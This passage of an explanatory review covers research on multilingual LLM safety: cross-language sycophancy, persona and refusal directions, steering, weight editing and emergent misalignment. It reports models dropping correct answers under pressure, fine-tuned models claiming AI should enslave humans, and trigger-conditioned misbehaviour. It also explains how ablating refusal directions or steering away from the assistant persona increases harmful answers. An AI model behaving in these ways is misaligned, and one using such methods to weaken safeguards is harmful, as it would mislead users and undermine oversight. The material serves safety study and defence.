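| Llama 3.1 8B | 21% | 28% | 42% | 9% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 39% | 26% | 25% | 10% |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 61% | 18% | 14% | 7% |

Llama and Qwen abandoned correct answers in similar shares of trials. Llama changed its answers more often overall (70%, compared with 51% for Qwen), but most of that difference comes from questions it had first answered wrongly. Counting all changed answers as sycophancy would therefore have made Llama look much more sycophantic than Qwen.

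Changing a wrong answer is not necessarily a fault, and in 40% to 45% of these cases the new answer was correct. But a model that picked at random from the three remaining options would be correct a third of the time, so the objections may have done little more than make the models guess again.

Qwen was more sycophantic in English, where its accuracy was highest, than in Japanese, where its accuracy was lowest. It gave up about 63% of its correct answers in English, while in Japanese it gave up 10% on one question set and 25% on the other. This pattern would be expected if preference training had made Qwen deferential mainly in English. But Qwen's developer is Chinese and probably also trained it heavily in Chinese, where it gave up only 22% and 32%. Because the training mix is not public, the audit cannot establish whether preference training explains the difference.

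Deference is also not fully separated from ignorance, because some correct answers are lucky guesses, and dropping a guess under pressure is different from dropping an answer the model knows. Llama answered 44% of the Japanese questions in one set correctly. If it guessed among four options whenever it did not know, about 42% of those correct answers were luck. Asking each question several times with the options in a different order would identify many of the guesses.

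Pokharel and Agrawal also tried to reduce the problem with instructions. When the models were asked to reason briefly in English before answering, the share of correct answers they abandoned fell by 16 to 34 percentage points. Asking for step-by-step reasoning without specifying English worked nearly as well in most cases. Since Qwen abandoned correct answers most often in English, the benefit probably came mainly from the reasoning rather than the use of English.

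None of the four audits can show that training in one language changed sycophancy in another. *Helpfulness Hurts* (2026) shows how a controlled experiment could test this, though it measured compassion instead of sycophancy. Researchers fine-tuned a model on English data alone, then tested it on 30 English and 84 non-English items. Fine-tuning on helpfulness examples damaged compassion more than fine-tuning on coding did, both in English and outside it. This was supervised fine-tuning, so preference training might have a different effect.

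### Finding the assistant's character inside a model

Sycophancy is only one trait of the character that a chat model presents. Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026), in *The Assistant Axis*, studied that character as a whole by looking at the internal states of three open models. They told each model to play 275 roles and answer the same 240 questions in each, and averaged the internal states over the answers to get a vector for each role. The vectors varied most between fantastical characters, such as ghosts and bards, and professional ones, such as consultants and reviewers. The default assistant character was close to the professional end.

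The researchers defined the assistant direction as the average default state minus the average role-playing state:

$$a = \bar h_{\text{default}} - \frac{1}{|R|}\sum_{r \in R} \bar h_r$$

Here $\bar h_r$ is the vector for role $r$ and $R$ is the set of roles. Adding a multiple of $a$ to the internal states while the model writes is called steering. Steering towards the assistant end made the models keep to their usual helpful and harmless behaviour, while steering away made them more willing to take on other identities. (Other researchers have found directions for refusal and for harmful personas.)

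Lu and colleagues worked only in English. *The Assistant Persona Differs Across Languages in Activation Space* repeats the procedure in 31 languages with one of their models, Qwen3-32B, using 30 roles and 50 questions. GPT-5.6 Sol translated the prompts, and a model judge picked out the answers that stayed fully in role. The comparison between a language's direction $a_L$ and the English one uses cosine similarity:

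$$\cos(a_L, a_{\text{en}}) = \frac{a_L \cdot a_{\text{en}}}{\lVert a_L \rVert \, \lVert a_{\text{en}} \rVert}$$

The result is 1 if the two directions are the same and close to 0 if they are unrelated.

### The assistant direction in 31 languages

The similarity to English ranged from 0.378 in Swahili to 0.911 in Spanish, with a mean of 0.743. Random variation between runs explains little of this range. Two separate runs in English had a similarity of 0.969, and two in Swahili had 0.886. If English and Swahili had the same direction, noise of this size would reduce their measured similarity only to about 0.93 (the square root of 0.969 × 0.886).

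The languages' directions still have much in common. Even a similarity of 0.378 is far from zero, while unrelated directions in a space with thousands of dimensions almost always have a similarity close to zero. The researchers also looked for the words that each direction makes the model more likely to produce. The top word was "recommendations" or "policies" in 26 of the 31 languages, which suits an assistant.

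Similarity to English rose with a language's share of Common Crawl (correlation 0.774). The similarity averaged 0.846 in high-resource languages, 0.777 in medium-resource ones and 0.577 in low-resource ones. The default and role-playing states were also further apart in languages with more web text. This could be partly because the model played its roles less well in low-resource languages, where only 38% of its answers stayed fully in role, compared with 82% in high-resource languages. But the correlation was the same when the researchers included all the answers.

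Similarity to English correlated even more strongly with the number of tokens per character (−0.875), a measure that also works for languages written without spaces, than with web share. Each still predicted similarity when the researchers put both into one regression. Having vocabulary that resembles English did not help predict similarity once they had accounted for web share.

Chinese was the main exception. It has plenty of web text, but its similarity to English was only 0.621, the lowest of any high-resource language. Its similarity to the other non-English languages averaged 0.509, compared with 0.785 among those languages. Yet the default and role-playing states were further apart in Chinese than in any other language. The paper suggests that Qwen's Chinese training may have added something to the assistant's character, such as stricter rule-following on political topics, but does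 not test this.

The Chinese result also shows that alignment is not necessarily weaker in a language whose direction differs from the English one. The researchers tested harmful requests in nine languages, combined with an instruction to play an amoral character. Without steering, Chinese was the only language in which no answer received the highest harmfulness score.

### Thresholds and steering

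The differences matter for activation capping, a safety method that Lu and colleagues proposed. It sets a minimum position along the assistant direction and raises any internal state that falls below it. They chose the minimum using English answers. In Qwen3-32B, the English default state is above this minimum, but the default states of all 30 other languages are below it. Capping would therefore alter the model's ordinary behaviour in those languages, most in the rarest ones.

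*The Assistant Persona Differs Across Languages in Activation Space* interprets this as the model starting closer to role-play in low-resource languages. Alternatively, Swahili text may produce different internal states from English for many reasons, and part of that difference may happen to lie along the English direction. In one check that favours the paper's view, harmful answers given in character were closer to the default state in low-resource languages than in high-resource ones. But the comparison covered only three low-resource and two high-resource languages, and the uncertainty ranges overlapped. The study did not apply capping, so capping's effect on answers in other languages is unknown.

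Steering tests behaviour more directly. In the nine languages, the model gave clearly harmful help with 51.1% of the role-play requests. Strong steering towards the assistant end reduced this to 22.9%, and steering away raised it to 57.7%. Steering away from the assistant with each language's own direction produced 2.1 points more harmful help than using the English direction. When steering towards the assistant, the own-language direction reduced harmful help slightly more at every strength, but the difference was statistically significant at only one, where it was 1.8 points.

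The English direction works almost as well for a developer who wants to make a model safer, because a difference of about two points is small next to a reduction of 28. Steering away had a much weaker effect overall, so a two-point difference was a substantial part of that effect. The averages could also hide larger differences in languages such as Swahili.

### What the correlation leaves open

It is unclear how much of the variation between languages comes from alignment training. Lu and colleagues found nearly the same main differences among roles in the pretrained version of Gemma 2 27B as in its chat version. Much of the assistant direction may therefore come from pretraining, and the Swahili direction may differ simply because the pretraining data contained little Swahili. Extracting the directions in all 31 languages before and after alignment training would show whether that training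 brings the directions closer together.

Bad translations could also account for part of the correlation, since no native speakers checked the translated prompts and errors would probably be most common in the languages with the least web text. The judge that selected the role-playing answers may also make more mistakes in rare languages. The same trend appeared in Gemma 2 27B, with a correlation of 0.834, and more weakly in Llama 3.3 70B, with 0.482. This makes it less likely that the result is peculiar to Qwen, but if all three models received the same translations, they would share any errors in them.

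## Shared internal representations, and tests of whether they explain transfer

When Li and colleagues trained models with DPO in English, toxicity fell in all 17 languages they tested. The leading explanation for such results is that a language model processes text in three stages. Its early layers turn words in any language into a representation of their meaning, its middle layers work on that representation, and its late layers turn the result into words in the language of the answer. If training in English teaches the model to refuse a harmful request based on its meaning, the model should also refuse the request in Swahili, as long as the Swahili words produce the same representation.

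Two findings fit this account. Some neurons in mGPT promote toxic words in several languages, and the assistant direction differs most from the English one in languages with little web text. Researchers have good causal evidence that languages share representations of meaning, but it is harder to show that trained behaviour, such as refusal, depends on those representations.

### Evidence for shared concepts

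Körner, Müller-Eberstein and colleagues (2026), in *When Meanings Meet*, looked for concepts shared across languages in EuroLLM-1.7B, a small model trained mainly on European languages. They used activation patching, which copies internal states from one run of a model into another. In one example, the model has to translate the Estonian word for "skirt" into French. The researchers replace the state at the Estonian word with an average of states from runs in which the model translated "mill" from Spanish to English and from Polish to Russian. If the model then writes "moulin", French for "mill", the average must have carried the concept independently of the language, because none of the averaged runs involved Estonian or French.

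They repeated this with 256 pairs of nouns at 26 points during pretraining. For most language pairs, the model produced the patched-in word at least as accurately as it normally translated that word, even early in training. How well a language connected to the shared concepts depended on its share of the training data. A manual check also showed that some apparent improvements in translation were only changes in behaviour, such as translating a word that the model would otherwise have copied.

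In *Can you map it to English?*, Ravisankar, Han and colleagues (2025) used the same technique on multiple-choice questions about short texts. They took questions that Llama 3.1 8B answered correctly in English but wrongly in another language, and copied the model's internal state from the English run into the other run. In certain middle layers, this often corrected the answer. The copied state might have carried only the letter of the correct option, so they also copied states from unrelated English questions with the same correct letter. These corrected fewer answers, so part of the benefit came from the meaning of the question.

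Both experiments concern how a model represents meaning. A model could accurately represent a harmful request in Swahili and still not refuse it, so researchers also need to test whether shared representations explain the transfer of refusal itself.

### How to compute a refusal direction

Most of these tests rely on a refusal direction, an activation direction along which a model becomes more likely to decline. Researchers send the model a set of harmful requests and a set of harmless ones, and record its internal state at a chosen layer $l$ and token position $i$, usually just before the answer begins. The direction is the difference between the two averages:

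$$r_{i,l} = \frac{1}{|H|}\sum_{t \in H} x_{i,l}(t) \; - \; \frac{1}{|B|}\sum_{t \in B} x_{i,l}(t)$$

$H$ is the set of harmful requests, $B$ is the set of harmless ones, and $x_{i,l}(t)$ is the state that request $t$ produces. Averaging over each set cancels most of the variation among its requests and keeps what distinguishes the two sets. Each combination of layer and position gives a candidate, and researchers keep the one that affects refusal most.

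To strengthen refusal, they add a multiple of this direction to the model's state. Suppose a state had only two coordinates, averaging (5, 2) for harmful requests and (1, 2) for harmless ones. The direction would be their difference, (4, 0). Adding half of it would move the averages to (7, 2) and (3, 2), so both would shift towards refusal but remain 4 apart. Adding the direction can therefore make a model decline more requests, but at that layer it doesn't help the model tell harmful requests from harmless ones.

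### Refusal directions in fourteen languages

In *Refusal Direction is Universal Across Safety-Aligned Languages*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025) machine-translated English requests into 13 other languages and computed a refusal direction in each from 128 harmful and 128 harmless requests. They tested models on 572 other harmful requests per language. They used the WildGuard classifier to label each answer as a refusal or not, from an English translation where necessary.

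Adding a refusal direction computed from English requests lowered Gemma 2 9B's unsafe-answer rate to 0% in most languages. In Yoruba, the only language in the study with very little text available, the rate fell from 58% to 28%. Directions computed from German and Thai requests worked about as well. Removing a refusal direction raised the rate across languages, which is further evidence that the same mechanism contributes to refusal in all of them.

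In Llama 3.1 8B, the directions for different languages were also nearly parallel, with consistently high cosine similarity around layer 12, where the researchers had extracted them. Some of this similarity may be unrelated to refusal. The harmful and harmless requests came from different English datasets, and every language had translations of the same requests. Any difference in topic or style between the datasets therefore appears in all 14 languages and makes the directions look more alike.

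If the directions are parallel, it is puzzling that models are so much less safe in some languages. Wang and colleagues suggest that models separate harmful requests from harmless ones less clearly outside English. They measured this with the silhouette score. For each request, let $a$ be the average distance from its state to the others in its own group, and $b$ the average distance to the states in the other group. The score is the average over all requests of

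$$s = \frac{b-a}{\max(a,b)}$$

It is close to 1 when the two groups are tight and far apart, and close to 0 when they overlap. The table compares it with the unsafe-answer rate before any change to the models.

| Model | Measure | English | German | Chinese | Thai | Yoruba |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | Unsafe answers | 1.9% | 3.5% | 11.9% | 10.0% | 82.9% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Silhouette score | 0.496 | 0.218 | 0.227 | 0.241 | 0.317 |
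| Qwen2.5 7B | Unsafe answers | 9.6% | 13.5% | 14.9% | 21.0% | 74.0% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | Silhouette score | 0.389 | 0.241 | 0.196 | 0.214 | 0.288 |
| Gemma 2 9B | Unsafe answers | 0.4% | 1.4% | 3.1% | 4.5% | 56.6% |
| Gemma 2 9B | Silhouette score | 0.306 | 0.288 | 0.283 | 0.276 | 0.230 |

English has the highest separation score in every model. In Gemma, the unsafe-answer rate rises steadily as the score falls. But in Llama and Qwen, Yoruba has the highest score of the four non-English languages and by far the worst safety. Wang and colleagues attribute this to the harmful Yoruba requests forming a compact group, which raises the score even if the group is not far from the harmless one. They may be right, but then the score is a poor measure of what they want to explain.

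Their other evidence for poor separation is more convincing. The harmful requests that models answered produced internal states between those of the two groups. When the researchers shifted those states towards the average of the declined requests, the models declined nearly all of them. But the measurements come from the layer where refusal begins. As they point out, a model has to recognise a request as harmful before declining it, and recognition may already have failed by that layer.

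### Belarusian, Bashkir and Tajik

A result from one very rare language is weak evidence for a claim about languages in general, so in October 2026 Ivanova repeated the experiment on Qwen2.5-14B with Belarusian, Bashkir (a Turkic language of Russia with about 1.1 million speakers) and Tajik (a close relative of Persian). The table shows the results of adding the English direction. The fourth column gives the fall in the unsafe-answer rate divided by the starting rate, and the last gives the silhouette score before the change.

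| Language | Unsafe answers, before | After | Share of the problem removed | Silhouette score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Belarusian | 24% | 1% | 96% | 0.169 |
| Bashkir | 88% | 41% | 53% | 0.046 |
| Tajik | 92% | 43% | 53% | 0.065 |

The English direction fixed nearly all of the problem in Belarusian and about half of it in Tajik and Bashkir. Ivanova describes the effect as weakest in Tajik because the highest rate remained there, although the rates in Tajik and Bashkir fell by the same proportion. In Gemma, the direction fixed 52% of the problem in Yoruba.

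The directions were not all parallel this time. Belarusian's was close to the English one, but Bashkir's was almost at right angles to it, with a cosine similarity of about −0.01. Ivanova compared the languages at every layer and found that the refusal signal was strongest around layers 35 to 40 for Bashkir and layers 20 to 25 for Tajik, whereas she had used layer 30 for English. Directions computed from Bashkir and Tajik requests had no reliable effect on refusal in any of the four languages, including their own.

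The English direction halved unsafe answers in Bashkir even though Bashkir requests produce almost no signal along it. This suggests that the later layers can produce a refusal whatever the language of the prompt, once the English signal is present. Bashkir requests seem unable to produce that signal themselves. If so, the languages share the mechanism that produces refusals more fully than they share the recognition of harmful requests that triggers it.

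These scores support this reading better than the scores in the 14-language study do. English had the highest separation (0.356), followed by Belarusian, Yoruba (0.085), Tajik and Bashkir. Ranking the languages by safety gives almost exactly the same order. But Yoruba scored 0.288 in the 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 and 0.085 in the 14-billion-parameter version, so the score depends heavily on the model and perhaps on the layer.

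Translation may account for some of the difference between languages. Ivanova lacks native command of the three languages and checked the machine translations using her knowledge of Russian, Turkish and Persian. She was least confident about Bashkir. A badly translated request may no longer sound harmful, which would both weaken the refusal signal and move the request closer to the harmless ones. Muddled replies also count as unsafe answers in her study. She reports the effect of adding the English direction only for harmful requests. Adding it also pushes harmless requests towards refusal, so some of the improvement may have come with more over-refusal.

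### Distance from English in four African languages

In *The Illusion of Cross-Lingual Safety in Low-Resource Languages* (August 2026), Oppong, Sahil and colleagues argued more strongly against a shared basis for safety. They studied Amharic, Hausa, Swahili and Twi (a language of Ghana) in Mistral 7B, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 7B. Native speakers on the team corrected machine translations of harmful English questions, then wrote a second version of each question in wording more natural to local speakers.

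For each language $L$, the researchers computed a direction $r_L$ in the usual way and measured how much of the English direction it contained:

$$\text{retained} = 100 \times \frac{r_{\text{en}} \cdot r_L}{r_{\text{en}} \cdot r_{\text{en}}} = 100 \times \cos(r_{\text{en}}, r_L) \times \frac{\lVert r_L \rVert}{\lVert r_{\text{en}} \rVert}$$

The second form shows that the retained share can be low for two reasons. The language's direction may point elsewhere, or it may point the same way but be shorter, which happens when the harmful and harmless averages are close together. These are the percentages for the literal translations at layer 16:

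| Model | Amharic | Hausa | Swahili | Twi |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 2.1 | −0.6 | −7.4 | 3.7 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | −7.4 | −1.6 | 27.3 | 5.8 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | −1.2 | 1.0 | −1.1 | 8.6 |

Eleven of the twelve values are below 10%. The exception is Swahili in Llama, whose direction has a cosine similarity of 0.46 with the English one and is about 59% as long. In the other eleven cases, the cosine similarity is between −0.15 and 0.14, so the values are low mainly because the directions are nearly perpendicular to the English one.

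Rewording the questions for local speakers made little difference. Within each language, the directions for the literal and localised versions had a cosine similarity of at least 0.95. Oppong and colleagues conclude that the models represent the harmful ideas but do not pass them on to the refusal mechanism.

However, their harmless prompts came from different sources depending on the language. The English prompts came from a dataset on prompt safety, the Twi prompts from a collection of translated sentences, and the Amharic, Hausa and Swahili prompts from two sets of instructions. The direction for Twi therefore partly reflects the difference between a harmful question and an ordinary sentence, regardless of how the model represents harm. Such mismatches would bring the similarity to English closer to zero. They could also explain why the literal and localised directions are so similar,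 because both are computed by subtracting the same harmless average. The studies by Wang and colleagues and by Ivanova avoid this problem by translating the same harmless requests into every language.

The study also lacks a language other than English in which the models are known to be safe. Oppong and colleagues say that no moderately resourced language could serve as such a control in open models of this size. But Llama 3.1 8B gave unsafe answers to only 3.5% of requests in German and 10.0% in Thai. If German also retained less than 10% of the English direction by this measure, a low value in Hausa would be weak evidence about safety.

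To connect the measure with behaviour, they calculated the probability that a model would begin its answer with one of a list of standard refusal phrases. This probability averaged only about 1%, but it is not a refusal rate, because a model can decline in many other words. It also doesn't match the geometry. It was only 0.2% in Swahili and highest, at 3.6%, in Hausa, which they describe as having the weakest transfer.

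It is also uncertain whether the models understood the requests. The paper offers a Swahili answer from Mistral as proof that the model understood a harmful request and complied, but the note beneath the example says the model's understanding was limited. Oppong and colleagues call their evidence correlational and recommend activation patching as a causal test. They also warn that tokenizers break up Amharic so badly that this alone could distort the measurements.

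### Mapping rare languages onto English

If a model fails to refuse a harmful request in Bengali because the request produces the wrong internal state, correcting that state should restore refusal. Liang, Wang and Wang (2026), in *Multilingual Safety Alignment Via Sparse Weight Editing*, tried this without further training. They first looked in the feed-forward layers for "safety neurons", whose activity differs sharply between harmful and harmless requests. Amplifying the English safety neurons reduced harmful answers in several languages. But low-resource languages shared fewer of these neurons with English than high-resource languages did, and they concluded that amplification could not be enough for those languages.

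They therefore changed the weights that feed into the safety neurons. Let each row of $X_L$ be the state that a harmful request in a low-resource language produces just before these neurons, and let $W$ be the existing weights. $Y$ is the activity that harmful English requests produce in the same neurons. The gap to close is $D = Y - X_L W$. The method looks for the change $\Delta W$ that minimises

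$$\lVert X_L \Delta W - D \rVert^2 + \gamma \lVert X_0 \Delta W \rVert^2 + \lambda \lVert \Delta W \rVert^2$$

The first term makes the low-resource requests activate the neurons as English ones do. In the second, $X_0$ holds states from harmless requests, and the penalty discourages changes that would affect them. The third keeps the change small. Setting the derivative to zero gives the answer directly:

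$$\Delta W = \left(X_L^\top X_L + \gamma X_0^\top X_0 + \lambda I\right)^{-1} X_L^\top D$$

If each matrix were a single number, with a state of 2 and a gap of 6, the weight change without penalties would be 3. If the penalties add 2 to the term in brackets, the change is 12/6, or 2, which closes 4 of the gap's 6 units. Liang and colleagues finally simplify the solution to a low-rank matrix, which keeps only its few most important patterns of change.

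They tested seven small models on 313 harmful requests per language. The table shows how many unsafe answers four of the models gave before and after the edit.

| Model | English | Chinese | Vietnamese | Japanese | Bengali | Hebrew |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 6 → 0 | 61 → 27 | 31 → 4 | 149 → 81 | 179 → 144 | 109 → 115 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 6 → 4 | 9 → 3 | 10 → 2 | 79 → 34 | 110 → 65 | 39 → 46 |
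| Qwen2.5 3B | 61 → 14 | 64 → 4 | 64 → 7 | 81 → 15 | 157 → 112 | 100 → 41 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 16 → 3 | 12 → 5 | 21 → 6 | 39 → 9 | 98 → 60 | 48 → 24 |

The paper says that the gains are particularly large for low-resource languages. In relative terms, however, Bengali gained less than Chinese, Vietnamese or Japanese in all seven models, with the edit removing between 16% and 41% of its unsafe answers. In the two Llama models, answers in Hebrew became slightly less safe.

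The edit also reduced unsafe answers in English in every model, from 61 to 14 in Qwen2.5 3B. If it only made other languages behave like English, English answers should not have changed, so part of the improvement must be a general increase in caution. Performance in mathematics and general knowledge mostly changed little, but the researchers did not test for over-refusal, so it is unclear how far this caution extends to harmless requests.

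The results still support the idea that a simple internal change can affect refusal in several languages at once. In Llama 3.2 1B, a rank-4 edit lowered the average unsafe-answer rate from 28.3% to 15.4%, while a rank-512 edit lowered it to 16.2%. The results are weaker evidence for transfer without data in the target language, because the method computes the edit from harmful requests translated into the low-resource languages. The paper calls its tests zero-shot because the test requests were new.

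MPO, a multilingual training method, made all five Qwen models safer than the edit did, but the edit worked better in both Llama models. Using both gave the lowest average number of unsafe answers in every model. This suggests that mismatched activity in these neurons is not the whole problem, since combining MPO with the edit reduced unsafe answers more than the edit alone.

### Reading harm from the middle layers

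Yang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *LASA*, leave the states of rare languages as they are and try to make better use of what those states already contain. Their method, Language-Agnostic Semantic Alignment, begins by finding the layer where meaning matters most and language least. They give a model the same requests in several languages and compute two silhouette scores at every layer. For $S_{\text{meaning}}$, each group is one request in all its translations. For $S_{\text{language}}$, each group is all the requests in one language. The chosen layer is the one with the largest difference:

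$$l^* = \arg\max_l \big(S_{\text{meaning}}(l) - S_{\text{language}}(l)\big)$$

States group by language in the early and late layers and by meaning in the middle ones, as the three-stage account predicts. The chosen layer was 14 of 32 in Llama 3.1 8B and 19 of 28 in Qwen2.5 7B. Across seven models, it was between 44% and 68% of the way through the network.

Next, the researchers freeze the model and train a small detector to tell harmful requests from harmless ones using the states at that layer. Finally, they train the model to take the detector's output into account when it answers. For this stage they use KTO, a preference method that learns from single answers marked as good or bad instead of from pairs. All the training data is in English, Chinese and Korean.

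LASA reduced the unsafe-answer rate of Llama 3.1 8B from 24.7% to 2.8%, averaged over ten languages and two sets of harmful requests. Ordinary KTO without the detector reduced it to 4.4%, so LASA's advantage looks small on average, at 1.6 percentage points. About 60% of that advantage comes from Swahili, and the table gives the unsafe-answer rates for that language.

| Model | Test set | Before training | KTO | ORPO | LASA |
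|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | MultiJail | 46% | 19% | 28% | 8% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | HarmBench | 58% | 25% | 23% | 16% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | MultiJail | 56% | 57% | 45% | 13% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | HarmBench | 86% | 73% | 56% | 25% |

Ordinary KTO eliminated Qwen2.5's unsafe answers in English on both test sets but barely reduced them in Swahili. Adding the detector cut the Swahili rates by more than two thirds. The differences in other languages were smaller and did not always favour LASA. On HarmBench, Qwen2.5's rate of unsafe answers in the other nine languages averaged 3.4% with LASA and 2.1% with ORPO.

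GPT-4o judged the answers and was least reliable in Swahili. In a check of 20 answers per language, it agreed with people on 80% of the Swahili answers and at least 95% of those in every other language. But the same judge scored every method, and errors at that rate would be unlikely to produce a gap as wide as the one between 57% and 13%.

This result counts against the simplest explanation, that a shared representation of meaning is enough for transfer. If it were, ordinary training in English, Chinese and Korean should have attached refusal to that representation and protected Swahili too. In Qwen2.5 it mostly did not, even though the model contained the information needed to recognise harmful Swahili requests, which a detector trained on no Swahili could find. Yang and colleagues argue that ordinary safety training works on the text itself and so partly ties refusal to the languages of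 the examples. The results were less extreme in Llama, where ordinary KTO more than halved the Swahili rates.

The choice of layer also matters. Moving Llama's detector closer to the input or the output made the model less safe. With the detector at the final layer, the average unsafe-answer rate was 8.0%, higher than with ordinary KTO. Late layers group states by language, so a detector there would be expected to generalise poorly.

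However, LASA does not show that refusal itself spreads through the shared representation. When the detector finds a harmful request, the system gives the model a short written note before it answers, labelling the request harmful and instructing the model to decline in the user's language. The recognition of harm transfers from English to Swahili, but the refusal comes from the written instruction. The detector could also flag harmless requests by mistake. The paper reports that scores on general knowledge, mathematics and conversation held up, but these tests contain few harmless requests that sound dangerous.

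LASA's success in Swahili is hard to reconcile with the measurements of Oppong and colleagues, who found that the Swahili direction in the same Qwen2.5 model retained none of the English one. They looked at layer 16 instead of layer 19, which might explain part of the disagreement. A detector trained on three languages can also learn to ignore features peculiar to English, which a direction computed from English alone cannot do. The mismatched harmless prompts in Oppong and colleagues' study are another likely cause. Researchers could settle the matter by applying the same detector to that study's Twi and Hausa questions.

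The detector depends on the model understanding the text. Across Qwen2.5 models of different sizes, its accuracy in Swahili rose with the model's score on a Swahili test of general knowledge, steeply at first and then more slowly. Yang and colleagues fit a curve that explains 98.8% of the variation, but the curve has three adjustable parameters and they list only six models in the series, so a close fit is unsurprising. The trend is still plausible, and it suggests that any such method will be limited in the rarest languages. Qwen2.5 7B and Llama 3.1 8B score a little over 40% on average on general knowledge in Swahili, Bengali and Javanese, where guessing would give 25%. In languages that a model understands less well than that, English safety training may transfer poorly because the model grasps too little of the text's meaning.

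## When later training in one language weakens alignment in others

If a model's languages share part of its alignment, later training that damages that part in one language should weaken alignment in the others too. This is a practical concern because companies often fine-tune chat models on their own data after the developer has finished safety training. Researchers have studied the effects of fine-tuning on bad examples from a narrow subject and on ordinary, harmless examples.

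### Emergent misalignment

In *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*, Betley, Warncke and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned GPT-4o and other models to write code with security flaws. The models then behaved badly in conversations unrelated to code, for example by claiming that AI should enslave humans. The researchers call this effect emergent misalignment. Nature Asia's Japanese summary of the paper reports that the fine-tuned GPT-4o gave misaligned answers to about 20% of a set of unrelated questions, compared with 0% for the original model.

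The flawed code alone does not seem to cause the effect. In the group's earlier paper, *Emergent Misalignment* (2025), the effect did not appear when users in the training examples asked for insecure code for a computer security class. This suggests the model learns less from the code than from what the code implies about the assistant writing it.

Studies of models' internal states support the same conclusion. Wang, Dupre la Tour and colleagues (2026), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, found several internal features that correspond to misaligned characters. A feature for a toxic character controlled emergent misalignment most strongly. Soligo, Turner and colleagues found that separately misaligned models represent misalignment in similar ways. If a model has roughly one character for all its languages, English examples that change this character should also change how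 the model behaves in Hindi.

### From English to Hausa and Yoruba

*Cross-Lingual Emergent Misalignment*, a workshop paper from the machine-learning conference ICML 2026, tested this prediction. The researchers fine-tuned Tiny Aya, a multilingual model with 3.35 billion parameters, on harmful English text, then tested it in English, Portuguese, Turkish, Hindi, Marathi, Urdu, Hausa and Yoruba. Misalignment appeared in all eight languages, but unevenly. The model seemed to have a misalignment direction shared across languages, and misalignment was strongest in the languages where the model's internal states overlapped most with that direction.

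The study's abstract gives no rates for individual languages, so the effect in Hausa could be nearly as large as in English or barely detectable. The link with overlap may just reflect how much pretraining text each language has. The same could be true of Li and colleagues' similar result for toxicity.

Still, the effect reached even Hausa and Yoruba, whereas Shen and colleagues could hardly teach Llama 2 to refuse harmful requests in Hausa, even with Hausa data. The contrast may arise because a model has to recognise a harmful request to refuse it, but can show a malicious character without recognising one. Tiny Aya may also know more Hausa than Llama 2 did.

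The misalignment could have stayed in English, because a model can learn to misbehave in some conditions and not in others. In *Emergent Misalignment*, models that learned to write insecure code only after a trigger were misaligned only when the trigger was present. All of Tiny Aya's harmful examples were in English, so English could have worked as a trigger, but the misalignment appeared in the other languages too. The comparison is loose, because English examples alone don't teach a model to behave differently in other languages. A stricter test would train a model on harmful examples in English and good ones in Hausa, then measure its behaviour in Yoruba.

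Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, warn that measured misalignment rates depend on the questions, the judge and the thresholds, and that a loss of ability can be counted as misalignment on the usual tests. This error is most likely in languages such as Hausa and Yoruba, where a small model may be least capable to begin with.

Repairing the damage may be harder than it first appeared. Wang, Dupre la Tour and colleagues restored alignment with a few hundred harmless examples. But in the experiments that Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026) ran for *An Emergent Mirage*, the apparent rapid recovery largely disappeared once they controlled for response length. The Tiny Aya abstract does not address whether a repair in English would also work in Hausa.

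### Harmless data in nine languages

Fine-tuning can weaken safety even when the data is harmless. Hawkins, Rawal and colleagues (2026) studied this in *The Heterogeneous Safety Impacts of Benign Multilingual Fine-Tuning*. They took 1,000 ordinary English instructions and responses, checked them for anything related to safety, and had a model translate them into Chinese, Danish, Greek, Hindi, Irish, Portuguese, Spanish and Tagalog. They then fine-tuned six small models from the Gemma 3, Llama 3.2 and Qwen3 families, using one language at a time.

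The researchers measured safety with 440 harmful requests on 44 topics. Native speakers checked every translated request and rewrote the inaccurate ones. The researchers tested each model in English and in the language of its fine-tuning data. The table shows unsafe-answer rates for the smallest model of each family.

| Model | Language of the data | English test, before | After | Test in the data's language, before | After |
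|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 1B | English | 30.2% | 65.5% | – | – |
| Gemma 3 1B | Portuguese | 30.2% | 72.0% | 17.7% | 60.3% |
| Gemma 3 1B | Hindi | 30.2% | 76.8% | 16.6% | 42.0% |
| Llama 3.2 1B | English | 34.5% | 38.4% | – | – |
| Llama 3.2 1B | Portuguese | 34.5% | 49.5% | 13.2% | 25.8% |
| Llama 3.2 1B | Hindi | 34.5% | 50.5% | 23.0% | 13.7% |
| Qwen3 0.6B | English | 83.2% | 69.8% | – | – |
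| Qwen3 0.6B | Portuguese | 83.2% | 72.5% | 65.7% | 43.0% |
| Qwen3 0.6B | Hindi | 83.2% | 36.5% | 42.3% | 4.8% |

The damage crossed languages. Hindi data made both Gemma and Llama less safe in English, and did more harm there than English data did. In Llama, English data raised the English rate by only 3.9 points, which is within the margin of error for 440 requests, while Portuguese and Hindi data raised it by 15 and 16 points.

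Qwen's rates probably fell because fine-tuning made the model worse at following instructions in general, not because it became safer. It also followed fewer harmless instructions after fine-tuning. Llama's lower rate in Hindi is harder to interpret. With a gentler training setting, the Hindi rate rose slightly instead, to 25.3%.

The larger models, with 3 or 4 billion parameters, mostly changed less but showed different patterns. Llama 3.2 3B became less safe in English whichever language the training data was in, but it became less safe in the training language itself only when that language was English, Hindi, Portuguese or Spanish. Gemma 3 4B hardly changed in English after training on English data, and generally became safer in English after training on other languages. But its rate of unsafe answers in Portuguese rose fourfold after training on Portuguese data, the largest relative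 increase that the paper highlights.

The paper also concludes that fine-tuning in other languages amplifies the effect of fine-tuning in English. In two thirds of cases, fine-tuning in another language changed the rate in that language by a larger factor than English fine-tuning changed the English rate. But most languages started from a lower rate than English, which inflates the ratio. Hindi data multiplied Gemma 3 1B's Hindi rate by 2.5, while English data multiplied its English rate by 2.2, but the Hindi rate rose by only 25.4 points, compared with 35.3 for English.

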